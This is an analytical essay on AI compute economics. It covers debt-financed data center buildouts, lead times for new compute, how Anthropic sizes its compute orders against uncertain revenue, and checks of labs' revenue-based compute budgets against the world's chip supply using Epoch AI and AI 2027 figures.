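The argument from expected revenue works for shareholders but not for lenders, who receive the same interest however well the lab does, so it gets weaker as more of the money comes from debt. If the part of Anthropic's chip debt that Broadcom guarantees were perfectly safe, the extra interest on the riskiest part would compensate lenders for only about a 2.5% chance per year of losing everything. (The chance of default could be higher, since lenders would recover something by selling the chips.) J.P. Morgan expects $4.1 trillion of AI-related debt,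 about three-quarters of its $5.5 trillion estimate for total investment. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection of about 40%, although he expects debt to fund 70% to 80% of the buildings and power supply.

Investors may also pay for market position. If the leading lab eventually takes most of the market, falling behind could cost more than overspending, so each company has a reason to build for a market share that the others also expect to win. If five companies each build enough for a third of the market, together they build two-thirds more than the market needs. Wachter and Wachter discuss this risk and recalculate the required productivity gain for each company alone, which ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Even a company that expected to be the only survivor would need AI to become at least twice as productive.

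### Telling a good bet from overbuilding

Wachter and Wachter's method can't detect a bubble, because it assumes the companies are right. They acknowledge this and conclude that if the productivity boom doesn't materialize, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Evidence of overbuilding has to come from what happens to the chips and who pays to use them.

High rental prices for older chips are a good sign, but the shortage behind them could reflect investors' optimism as much as customers' demand. Labs are among the biggest renters, and they use much of their compute for research, which investors partly fund. The margin between what customers pay and what it costs to serve them is better evidence, and Anthropic's widened greatly between 2025 and 2026. That evidence would be stronger if the margin lasted beyond the shortage, because Cahn mainly worried that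 competition between data centers would push prices down to running costs, as it often does for airlines.

Idle chips would be a clear warning of weak demand. SiliconANGLE reported in November 2025 that companies running their own clusters of 1,000 or more chips often used less than 30% of the capacity, while the cloud companies' chips were busy. The low usage may reflect the companies' inexperience more than weak demand, and they own far fewer chips than the hyperscalers.

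A fall in investment wouldn't prove that companies had overbuilt. In Wachter and Wachter's most cautious scenario, AI does become 2.7 times as productive, with no further gains. Investment then settles at $441 billion a year, well under half the 2027 figure, because companies only need to replace worn-out equipment.

Railroads are the usual example of an overbuilt technology that turned out to be worthwhile. US track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Railroads abandoned about 63% of it, but only decades later, after cars and highways took their traffic. Cahn accepts the comparison but adds that many railroad investors lost their money anyway.

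Unlike railway track, which could wait for traffic if it was laid too early, chips lose most of their value within a few years. If a $100 billion cluster stood idle for its first two years while interest accrued, the owner would have three years left to recover the cost, and the required revenue would rise from $55 billion to about $95 billion a year.

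## How long does it take for revenue to become working compute?

A lab can wait from a few weeks to about five years for new compute, depending on whether the chips, the building and the power supply already exist. The table gives examples of each stage. Most come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, and the details of Anthropic's buildout come from Epoch AI's later case study.

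| Stage | Usual time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and financing | Months | Anthropic announced its $50B plan in November 2025, and lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026 |
| Power | 2–3 years for a large new plant | Large US plants have historically taken 2 to 6 years |
| Construction | 1–2 years, longer for the largest sites | xAI built Colossus in 122 days; Crusoe planned to have 1.2 GW in Abilene in 2026, two years after starting; Meta's Hyperion will take 4 to 5 years |
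| Chip delivery | About 6 months for tens of thousands of chips | Meta took 6 months to add 10,000 A100s; Anthropic's Google chips arrive in about 16 batches over a little more than a year |
| Start-up | Weeks, for a cluster that already runs | Anthropic expected the use of Colossus 1 within a month of its May 2026 deal |

The stages overlap, so adding them up overstates the delay. Developers can apply for permits before they have financing, and they open large sites one building at a time. Anthropic also saved time by working with several developers who already had power connections and permits. The first racks for the plan it announced in November 2025 were arriving by August 2026, nine months later. Lenders expect to have paid out about 70% of the chip money by summer 2027, about 20 months after the announcement. The developers' lead times were longer than Anthropic's because they had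 started work on their sites earlier.

Anthropic's other deals vary just as much. The delivery dates below come from Anthropic's May 2026 announcement and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

| Supplier | Agreed | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, up to 5 GW | April 2026 | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom, 5 GW | April 2026 | Starts in 2027 |
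| SpaceX, Colossus 1, over 300 MW | May 2026 | Within a month |
| SpaceX, all agreements | May to October 2026 | Complete in December 2026 |

### Do bigger clusters take longer?

Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by around a year for every tenfold increase in compute, because larger amounts of compute depend on things that take longer to build. A small lab can rent chips from a cloud company almost immediately. A large one needs new data centers and power plants, and at still larger scales the chip industry needs new factories, known as fabs.

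| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30M | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30M–$1B | 6 months |
| A data center | $3B | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10B–$30B | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30B | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge fab | $300B | 4–5 years |

A straight line through the midpoints of these rows, with rented chips placed at $30 million, gives about one year per tenfold increase, or about nine months without the new fab. Epoch AI cautions that the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months", which doesn't match its main figure of a year. Eight to twelve months is a fair summary. Epoch AI also counts the time until a new model is on the market, so its lead times include some work that comes after the chips are running.

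Epoch AI argues that longer lead times slow growth because investors don't know what a much bigger cluster will earn. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide on the next one. Longer lead times delay each of these decisions.

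Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it thought had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The five-year delay is surprisingly long, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases and should add less than two years to the lead time. Accumulating delays would explain the difference. OpenAI needs a little over five yearly steps of 2.2-fold growth, and each step lengthens the lead time by about four months. If every step takes a year plus all the extra lead time so far, the extra time adds up to about five years. But if the lab orders each round before the previous one has paid off, the steps overlap and the total delay is closer to two years.

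So far the labs have mostly ordered compute in advance. Anthropic signed its Amazon and Google deals when little of the capacity from its November plan could have arrived. OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold trend, although rising chip prices will have absorbed some of the money. These plans count against an early slowdown, but the largest projects are only now reaching the sizes where Epoch AI expects the worst delays. Hyperion fits Epoch AI's argument well, while Colossus shows that a determined company can build in months. Epoch AI also notes that better benchmarks could let investors judge a model's economic value before it goes on sale.

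### What a wrong guess costs

A lab sizes its compute order for the revenue it expects at delivery, so an error in its revenue forecast becomes an equally large error in its compute. If delivery takes 18 months, revenue that triples every year will be 5.2 times today's level when the compute arrives, while revenue that doubles every year will be 2.8 times. A lab that planned for tripling and got doubling will have ordered 84% too much, and one that planned for doubling and got tripling will have only 54% of what it needs.

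| Delay | Revenue at 3× a year | Revenue at 2× a year | Planned 3×, got 2× | Planned 2×, got 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7× | 1.4× | 22% too much | 18% too little |
| 1 year | 3× | 2× | 50% too much | 33% too little |
| 18 months | 5.2× | 2.8× | 84% too much | 46% too little |
| 2 years | 9× | 4× | 125% too much | 56% too little |
| 3 years | 27× | 8× | 238% too much | 70% too little |

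The two mistakes have different consequences. Suppose a lab has a run rate of $10 billion, plans to spend half its revenue on compute, and plans to use half of that compute to serve customers. Its other costs take 20 cents of each dollar, and the delay is 18 months.

If the lab plans for its revenue to triple but it only doubles, the lab owes $26 billion a year for compute and earns $28 billion. After its other costs, it loses more than $3 billion a year. It has $19 billion of compute left for research instead of the planned $13 billion, so its models may improve faster if it can keep paying.

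If the lab plans for demand to double and it triples instead, the lab has $14 billion of compute while customers want to buy $52 billion of AI. Serving them all would leave about $1 billion of compute for research. If the lab keeps the planned $7 billion for research, it can sell only $28 billion and has to turn away the other $24 billion in demand. It still makes a healthy profit but loses a lot of customers to rivals.

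Fixed contracts make overbuying harder to correct. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was for contracts that it couldn't cancel or that required payment even if it didn't use the compute. If the invented lab had the same terms and canceled all the compute it could, it would still have 47% more than it needed.

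### How Anthropic plans

Anthropic needs a year or two to build or reserve data centers, so it has to order compute before it knows how much revenue it will have. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 why this makes him cautious. Anthropic had about $10 billion of annualized revenue at the start of the year, after growing tenfold a year. If he assumed that growth would continue, he would order $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion by then.

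The example assumes that compute costs as much as the lab earns. If compute cost half of expected revenue, revenue could fall 50% short before the compute bill exceeded it. Amodei made a similar point when he called margins the buffer between buying too much compute and buying too little.

He said profit comes largely from guessing demand wrong. A lab that underestimates demand makes money but has too little compute for research, while one that overestimates it loses money and has plenty. He doesn't think the extra research makes up for the loss, because each additional dollar spent on training improves a model less than the last. By his account, Anthropic bought enough compute for strong growth but not for a tenfold increase.

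Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in May, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business" (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*). He added that a lab that buys too little can't stay at the frontier.

According to the interview transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao's team decides how much compute to buy by modeling a range of outcomes over one to two years, which he calls a cone of uncertainty, and working backwards to the compute each outcome would need. It aims for the upper part of the range. The range is very wide because small differences in weekly growth compound. Over 18 months, growth of 2% a week multiplies revenue by 4.7, and growth of 3% a week multiplies it by 10.

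### Eightyfold growth

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate*, Amodei told a developer conference in May that the company had tried to plan for tenfold yearly revenue growth but had seen 80-fold growth in the first quarter of 2026, which was why it had "difficulties with compute". In the fuller version in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, the plans ranged from little growth to tenfold growth. He had said in February that Anthropic hadn't bought enough compute for tenfold growth.

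The 80-fold growth is an annualized rate, so revenue roughly tripled over the quarter. Tenfold yearly growth, the top of the planned range, would have multiplied it by 1.8. Revenue at the end of March was therefore about 1.7 times the highest planned level. VentureBeat describes the company as beating its forecasts by a factor of eight, but that compares the annualized rates.

Even if growth has slowed enough since then to bring the increase for all of 2026 back to about tenfold, Anthropic will have been short of compute for most of the year.

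Customers noticed the shortage quickly. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had capped usage during peak hours and that OpenAI had responded by promising to double its own limits. Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours and acknowledged that demand was straining its infrastructure and hurting reliability. It later traced some of the trouble, several weeks of poor performance in its coding tool Claude Code, to three software bugs rather than the shortage.

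Most of the capacity Anthropic had already ordered wasn't due until late 2026 or early 2027. On 6 May it announced a deal with SpaceX to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's xAI. The deal gave it access to over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The same day, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on its paid plans, ended the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers, and raised limits for developers using its Opus models.

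The chips were available because another company had more than it needed. Musk said training had already moved to a newer cluster, Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. VentureBeat says the chips were spare because xAI's chatbot, Grok, never attracted enough users to fill Colossus 1.

### Faster ways to adjust

Renting an existing cluster can cut the delay from more than a year to a few weeks, but only if one is available. A single lab can relieve a shortage by renting more easily than the whole industry can. Rao says Anthropic looks for near-term compute wherever it can get it, but that such compute makes up a shrinking share of the total as the company grows.

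A lab can also move chips from research to serving. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, which Rao says it can reassign on fairly short notice. He also says the company won't cut compute for model development below a certain level, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. Anthropic's staff use enough compute to generate billions of dollars of revenue by serving customers.

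The time a lab gains by shifting compute to serving customers depends on how fast demand is growing. If Anthropic raised the share of its compute that serves customers from 27%, roughly its level in the first half of 2026, to 37%, it could sell about 37% more. That would cover a little over three months of growth if revenue were tripling every year, but less than one month if it were tripling every quarter, as it was in early 2026.

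More efficient models help in the same way, because a lab that halves the computing power needed per task can serve twice as many tasks with the same chips. Rao says each new version of Opus has been cheaper to run for the same amount of text, and Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price.

A lab can raise prices without new hardware or engineering. If customers kept their total spending the same, the example lab with 54% of the compute it needs would have to raise prices 84% to bring usage down to what it can supply. It would then earn the full $52 billion in revenue on compute sized for $28 billion. Usage limits are similar to a price increase, since subscribers get less for the same monthly fee. Anthropic mostly used limits, and it has since cut some prices even though demand still exceeds its supply.

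These adjustments let revenue grow before new compute arrives, so a model with a single fixed delay will tend to get the timing wrong. It will also miss compute that a lab rents at short notice after a surge in sales.

### Choosing a lag and testing it

Eighteen months is a reasonable delay to assume for compute that a lab orders under large contracts, with 12 and 24 months as alternatives. Anthropic reports 12–18 months, Amodei gives a "year or two", and most of the November 2025 buildout will take 20 months. Two to three years is more realistic for a gigawatt site that a lab develops from scratch. Compute that a lab rents from an existing cluster needs a separate delay of about one quarter.

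To test an assumed delay against past data, a forecaster should compare compute spending with the revenue the lab expected when it placed its orders, because nobody knew the actual revenue then. The table makes a rough version of this comparison for Anthropic, using the highest revenue forecast reported for each year. The 2026 figures assume that compute spending in the fourth quarter matches the third and that revenue stays at October's pace.

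| Year | Compute | Highest forecast | Compute ÷ forecast | Actual revenue | Compute ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.3B | $4B | 1.8 | $4.59B | 1.6 |
| 2026 | about $28.7B | $18.4B | 1.6 | about $54B | 0.5 |

Compute spending fell by two-thirds relative to actual revenue but stayed at a similar multiple of forecast revenue, as would be expected if labs order compute far in advance. Two years of data can't establish this pattern, and it would not hold with Anthropic's lower forecast of $2 billion for 2025.

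Quarterly changes suggest a much shorter delay. The next table compares the growth in Anthropic's compute spending with its revenue growth one quarter earlier.

| Quarter | Revenue growth in the previous quarter | Compute growth in this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| Q4 2025 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Q1 2026 | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| Q2 2026 | 2.3× | 1.6× |
| Q3 2026 | 2.4× | 1.8× |

The faster revenue grew in one quarter, the faster compute spending grew in the next. The correlation between the logarithms of the two growth figures is 0.99, compared with −0.3 for revenue growth in the same quarter and 0.2 for revenue growth two quarters earlier. Five pairs of numbers would match in order by chance once in 120 tries, or somewhat more often because there are several delays to choose from.

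Orders placed 12–18 months earlier can't have been a response to the previous quarter's sales. Most likely, long contracts set the general level of Anthropic's compute spending, while short-notice purchases caused much of the variation. Consistent with this, short-term deals made up about half of its third-quarter compute bill.

The quarterly pattern predicts a compute bill of about $11.6 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach their full level in December. If the bill is far above $11.6 billion, delivery schedules probably affect compute spending more than the previous quarter's sales do.

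## Does the revenue forecast fit within the world's supply of compute?

A forecast based on revenue can predict that a lab will buy more chips than factories can make. A top-down forecast avoids this by starting from the world's total AI compute and estimating one lab's share. It can also be used to check a revenue-based budget, because a budget that would take nearly all the world's compute must be wrong.

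### The supply model in AI 2027

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 is mostly top-down. He splits growth in the world's AI compute into two parts. Chip efficiency, the computing power of a given area of chip, grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, continuing a trend that Epoch AI had measured. Chip production, the total area of AI chips that factories turn out, grows by a factor of 1.65. Dean then assumes that the leading lab's share of the total grows by a factor of 1.5:

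> world compute: 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25 times a year
>
> leading lab's compute: 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year

Over three years, world compute grows more than tenfold and the leading lab's compute about fortyfold.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock at year end (H100-equivalents) | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
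| Spending on AI data centers | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Power for AI data centers | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

Dean uses OpenAI to illustrate the leading lab. OpenAI's share of world compute rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, while Anthropic's rises from 4% to 11%. With xAI and the frontier AI work inside Google and Meta included, the combined share of the five American developers rises from 21% to 65%.

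That requires other users' shares to shrink. In Dean's projection, other American users fall from 23% to 11%, and users outside the US and China fall from 18% to 11%. Google devotes 90% of its own compute to frontier AI, up from around 30%. The 1.5 is therefore a judgment about which buyers will outbid the others, while the 2.25 is based on factory plans and chip designs.

### What Epoch AI has measured since

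By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dean had forecast 18 million. The count includes chips not yet installed, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The stock of compute tripled in 2025, faster than Dean's figure of 2.25 times. Growth has since slowed a little. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about 6 times in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its Rubin chips by July. Data from a single quarter can also be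 misleading. For example, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| | AI 2027 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18M | 20M sold, 12M–16M running |
| Growth of the world stock | 2.25× a year | 3× in 2025, 2.6× in the latest year |
| Leading lab's compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6M | 1.7M (OpenAI) |
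| Leading lab's growth in 2025 | 3.4× | 4.5× (OpenAI) |
| AI data center spending, 2026 | $600B | Approaching $1T a year |

The 1.6 million figure is Dean's estimate of 460,000 for the end of 2024 multiplied by 3.4. OpenAI started 2025 with less compute than he thought, about 386,000 H100-equivalents, but its compute grew faster, by a factor of 4.5. The world's compute grew by a factor of 3, so OpenAI's share grew by a factor of 1.5, as Dean had assumed.

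If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027, a third more than Dean forecast for each year. Spending is further ahead of his forecast than the number of chips is, partly because the price of compute has not fallen as fast as he expected.

### How much of it the labs use

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them.

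The estimate for OpenAI starts from the power capacity of its data centers, which OpenAI disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at about that time. Dividing the power by what each type of chip and its server draws gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. That is 11% of running chips if there are 16 million, or 15% if there are 12 million.

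OpenAI's chip count is uncertain partly because it is unclear what "1.9 gigawatts" covers. Epoch AI thinks the figure most likely refers to the computing equipment, but allows a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips. A second method gives nearly the same count. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, enough to rent about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the prices of the time.

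The other estimates are weaker. Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, so it is a rival's guess. Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI labs use, and neither discloses the split. Epoch AI updated its figures for all five developers in September. The table divides those figures by both estimates of the running stock.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16M | Share of 12M |
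|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25M–2.19M | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84M–1.72M | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61M–1.64M | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55M–0.70M | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13M | | 38% | 51% |

With the slower installation time, the five come to about half, so "under half" is likely but not certain. The table also leaves out the servers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. They could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total.

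The rest of the world's compute has several uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using its Gemini models. Meta and Google also run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see. Smaller AI companies, companies running freely downloadable models, and developers of image, video, biology and robotics models use much of what remains.

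Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little, so they can only use a larger share if these companies and smaller cloud providers rent them more.

### When a lab runs out of room

If a lab has 12.5% of the world's compute, the middle of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, and its share grows 1.5-fold a year, it would have 50% in about three and a half years, in mid-2029. It would own or rent all of the world's compute by early 2031. At some point along the way, the lab's compute could grow only as fast as the world's total, so its growth would fall from 3.4-fold to 2.25-fold a year.

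The growth rate could fall further. Dean expects chip production to grow by a factor of only about 1.25 a year after 2027, when AI chips start to use up the capacity of the most advanced factories. Multiplying that by 1.35 for efficiency gives about 1.7 a year, half the leading lab's previous growth rate.

Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic together. If the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's total instead grows at its recent rate of 2.6 times a year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years.

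To keep growing fourfold a year after that, the labs would need the whole industry to grow as fast. Epoch AI calculates that annual capex would have to more than double every year, and roughly triple if chips' value for money improves at its usual rate of about 30% a year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, tripling would bring capex to about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029, which is more than 8% of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

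Slower growth in spending wouldn't stop AI progress. If spending on chips stayed at its 2027 level and chips kept improving by 30% a year, the stock of 137 million H100-equivalents projected from the sales trend would still grow about 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029, because new chips add to the old ones. Labs can also keep training new models on a fixed amount of compute.

### Who pays for the supply

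The hyperscalers pay for most of the new compute. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure (capex) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, grew about 23% a year. If those trends continue, capex will overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

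The date differs by company. Oracle had already crossed the line and Amazon was about to. If the trend continued, Alphabet would cross in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Choosing a different starting quarter moves the combined date a quarter earlier or later, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter.

The forecast seems to have been about right, since Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a negative combined free cash flow in the third quarter. By the spring, Amazon's 12-month free cash flow had already fallen to $1.2 billion from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow had risen 30%, according to The Next Web (2026).

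All five companies are still profitable, but they now need outside money to keep growing their capex. They had raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds by early June 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares. FactSet (2026) also lists large-scale leasing among the new sources of finance.

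Wall Street expected the hyperscalers' 2026 capex to be about $730 billion. If their cash flow is also about $730 billion in 2026, and both capex and cash flow continue on their current trends, they will need around $340 billion of outside money in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, growing 70% a year | $730B | $1.24T | $2.11T |
| Operating cash flow, growing 23% a year | $730B | $0.90T | $1.10T |
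| Outside money needed | None | $0.34T | $1.01T |

The companies could plausibly raise the $340 billion for 2027, since they raised three-quarters of that amount in about five months of 2026. Forecasts of $1.09 trillion to $1.16 trillion for that year are also slightly below the trend. Raising $1 trillion in 2028 would be far harder unless AI had increased the hyperscalers' cash flow well above its trend by then, a possibility that Epoch AI's extrapolation leaves out.

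### Memory and packaging

Besides money, chip production may limit AI compute. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. Dean expected both to hold back chip production until 2027. He first estimated that factories could double their output of each every year, then lowered his estimate to about 1.65 times a year because newer designs are harder to make.

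He didn't expect a shortage of processors at first. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all AI chips. They used at most 3% of its most advanced production lines in 2023, and would use no more than about 40% in 2027 even if their production doubled every year.

Dean correctly predicted the bottlenecks. A March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and memory, not processors, limited AI chip output in 2025. But he was somewhat too pessimistic about how tight the bottlenecks would be. If chips became 1.35 times as efficient each year, as he assumed, the measured 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing power implies that production grew about 1.85-fold a year.

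Memory has become expensive. It makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Only three companies supply most of it, and the bank Jefferies says they have unprecedented power to set prices (New Kerala, *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*, 2026). A hyperscaler whose capex rises 70% may therefore get much less than 70% more memory, and some of the growth in spending will be inflation.

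A count of H100-equivalents can also understate the chips' value to a lab. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So revenue from agents has more room to grow than the chip count suggests. Demand may still outgrow that capacity. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that a compute crunch was probably near and would raise the price of the best models, while everyday users moved to cheaper ones.

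### Checking a revenue forecast against supply

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion and were spending about $90 billion a year on compute, or 86 cents per dollar of revenue. If revenue triples in the next year, the run rate would be $315 billion in August 2027. In August 2028 it would be $945 billion on the constant curve, or $610 billion on the decaying curve with d = 0.6.

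For worldwide AI data center spending, the example uses Dean's figures up to 2025, then $800 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.9 trillion in 2028. The 2028 figure assumes that the 70% trend continues.

The labs' compute spending is better compared with the yearly cost of all the AI machines in use, which is about a quarter of their up-front cost. Dividing it by the world's AI spending in the same year gives 25% in 2027, which makes the forecast look like it fits within supply, but this compares a yearly bill with an up-front price.

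> yearly cost of the world's AI compute ≈ ¼ × (all earlier AI capex + half of this year's)

The formula includes only half of the current year's capex because the rest hasn't been installed yet. It gives $145 billion for 2025, $295 billion for 2026, about $530 billion for 2027 and $910 billion for 2028. By Epoch AI's figures, the two labs spent about $23 billion on compute in 2025. That is 16% of the formula's total for the year, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that they had 15% to 20% of the world's running compute.

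The table shows the labs' share with a fixed compute-to-revenue ratio and with an elasticity of 0.75, halfway between Anthropic's 0.6 and OpenAI's 0.9.

| Case | Labs' compute spending per year | Share of that year's AI capex | Share of the world's yearly compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | $90B | 11% | 31% |
| August 2027, fixed ratio | $270B | 25% | 51% |
| August 2027, elasticity 0.75 | $205B | 19% | 39% |
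| August 2028, constant growth, fixed ratio | $810B | 43% | 89% |
| August 2028, constant growth, elasticity 0.75 | $470B | 25% | 52% |
| August 2028, decaying growth, fixed ratio | $520B | 28% | 58% |
| August 2028, decaying growth, elasticity 0.75 | $335B | 18% | 37% |

About 35% of the world's compute is out of the labs' reach, because Google's own uses take about an eighth, Meta has about a tenth, and Dean puts China at about 13%. The two labs must share the remaining 65% or so with everyone else, including SpaceXAI, smaller developers and all other cloud customers. A share of 89% is therefore impossible. Shares of 50% to 60% would mean that the two labs had taken almost everything available, while 37% to 39% looks ambitious but believable.

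Counting chips gives a similar answer. The two labs had about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, their share will be 28% at the end of 2026 and 43% at the end of 2027.

When the share comes out too high, the compute-to-revenue ratio is the first input to doubt. Switching from a fixed ratio to an elasticity of 0.75 cuts the constant-growth share in 2028 from 89% to 52%, and labs' ratios have already fallen a lot when revenue grew faster than the supply of chips. The second input to doubt is the revenue growth rate. Replacing constant growth with decaying growth lowers the share from 89% to 58%, and revenue growth probably would slow if the labs couldn't get enough chips to serve their customers.

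A larger world supply of compute is the least likely way for the forecast to fit. To lower the share of world compute it requires from 89% to 50% by August 2028, AI capex that year would have to be about $7.6 trillion, four times the figure in the example, and factories could not make enough memory in time.

The dollar share can also overstate the labs' share of chips because the labs pay more than the going rate. Anthropic's short-term deals cost significantly more than its long contracts, so the 31% for 2026 is probably higher than Anthropic and OpenAI's share of the world's chips.

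### Short and long horizons

For the next year or so, revenue and signed contracts are a better guide to one lab's budget than the world's total compute. The labs' share of that total is still small enough for them to outbid other users, and the total doesn't show which lab will do so. Anthropic's compute grew about 5.7-fold in 2025, from 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million. Applying Dean's 3.4-fold growth for a leading lab to Anthropic would have given about 700,000.

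Beyond about three years, the world's supply of compute predicts a lab's compute spending better than its revenue does. Errors in forecasting revenue growth compound, while the world's output of compute depends on factories, power plants and hyperscaler budgets, which change more slowly. Dean's supply forecast was only about 10% too low after its first year. The share of the world's compute assumed for the lab also matters much less by then, because a lab that already has a third can at most triple its share, however fast its revenue grows.

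For 2028, which falls in between, a forecaster should calculate both and use the lower one. Supply forecasts partly depend on revenue, however, because the hyperscalers are building partly to fill orders from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the labs' revenue is lower than expected, the world's supply will probably grow more slowly too.
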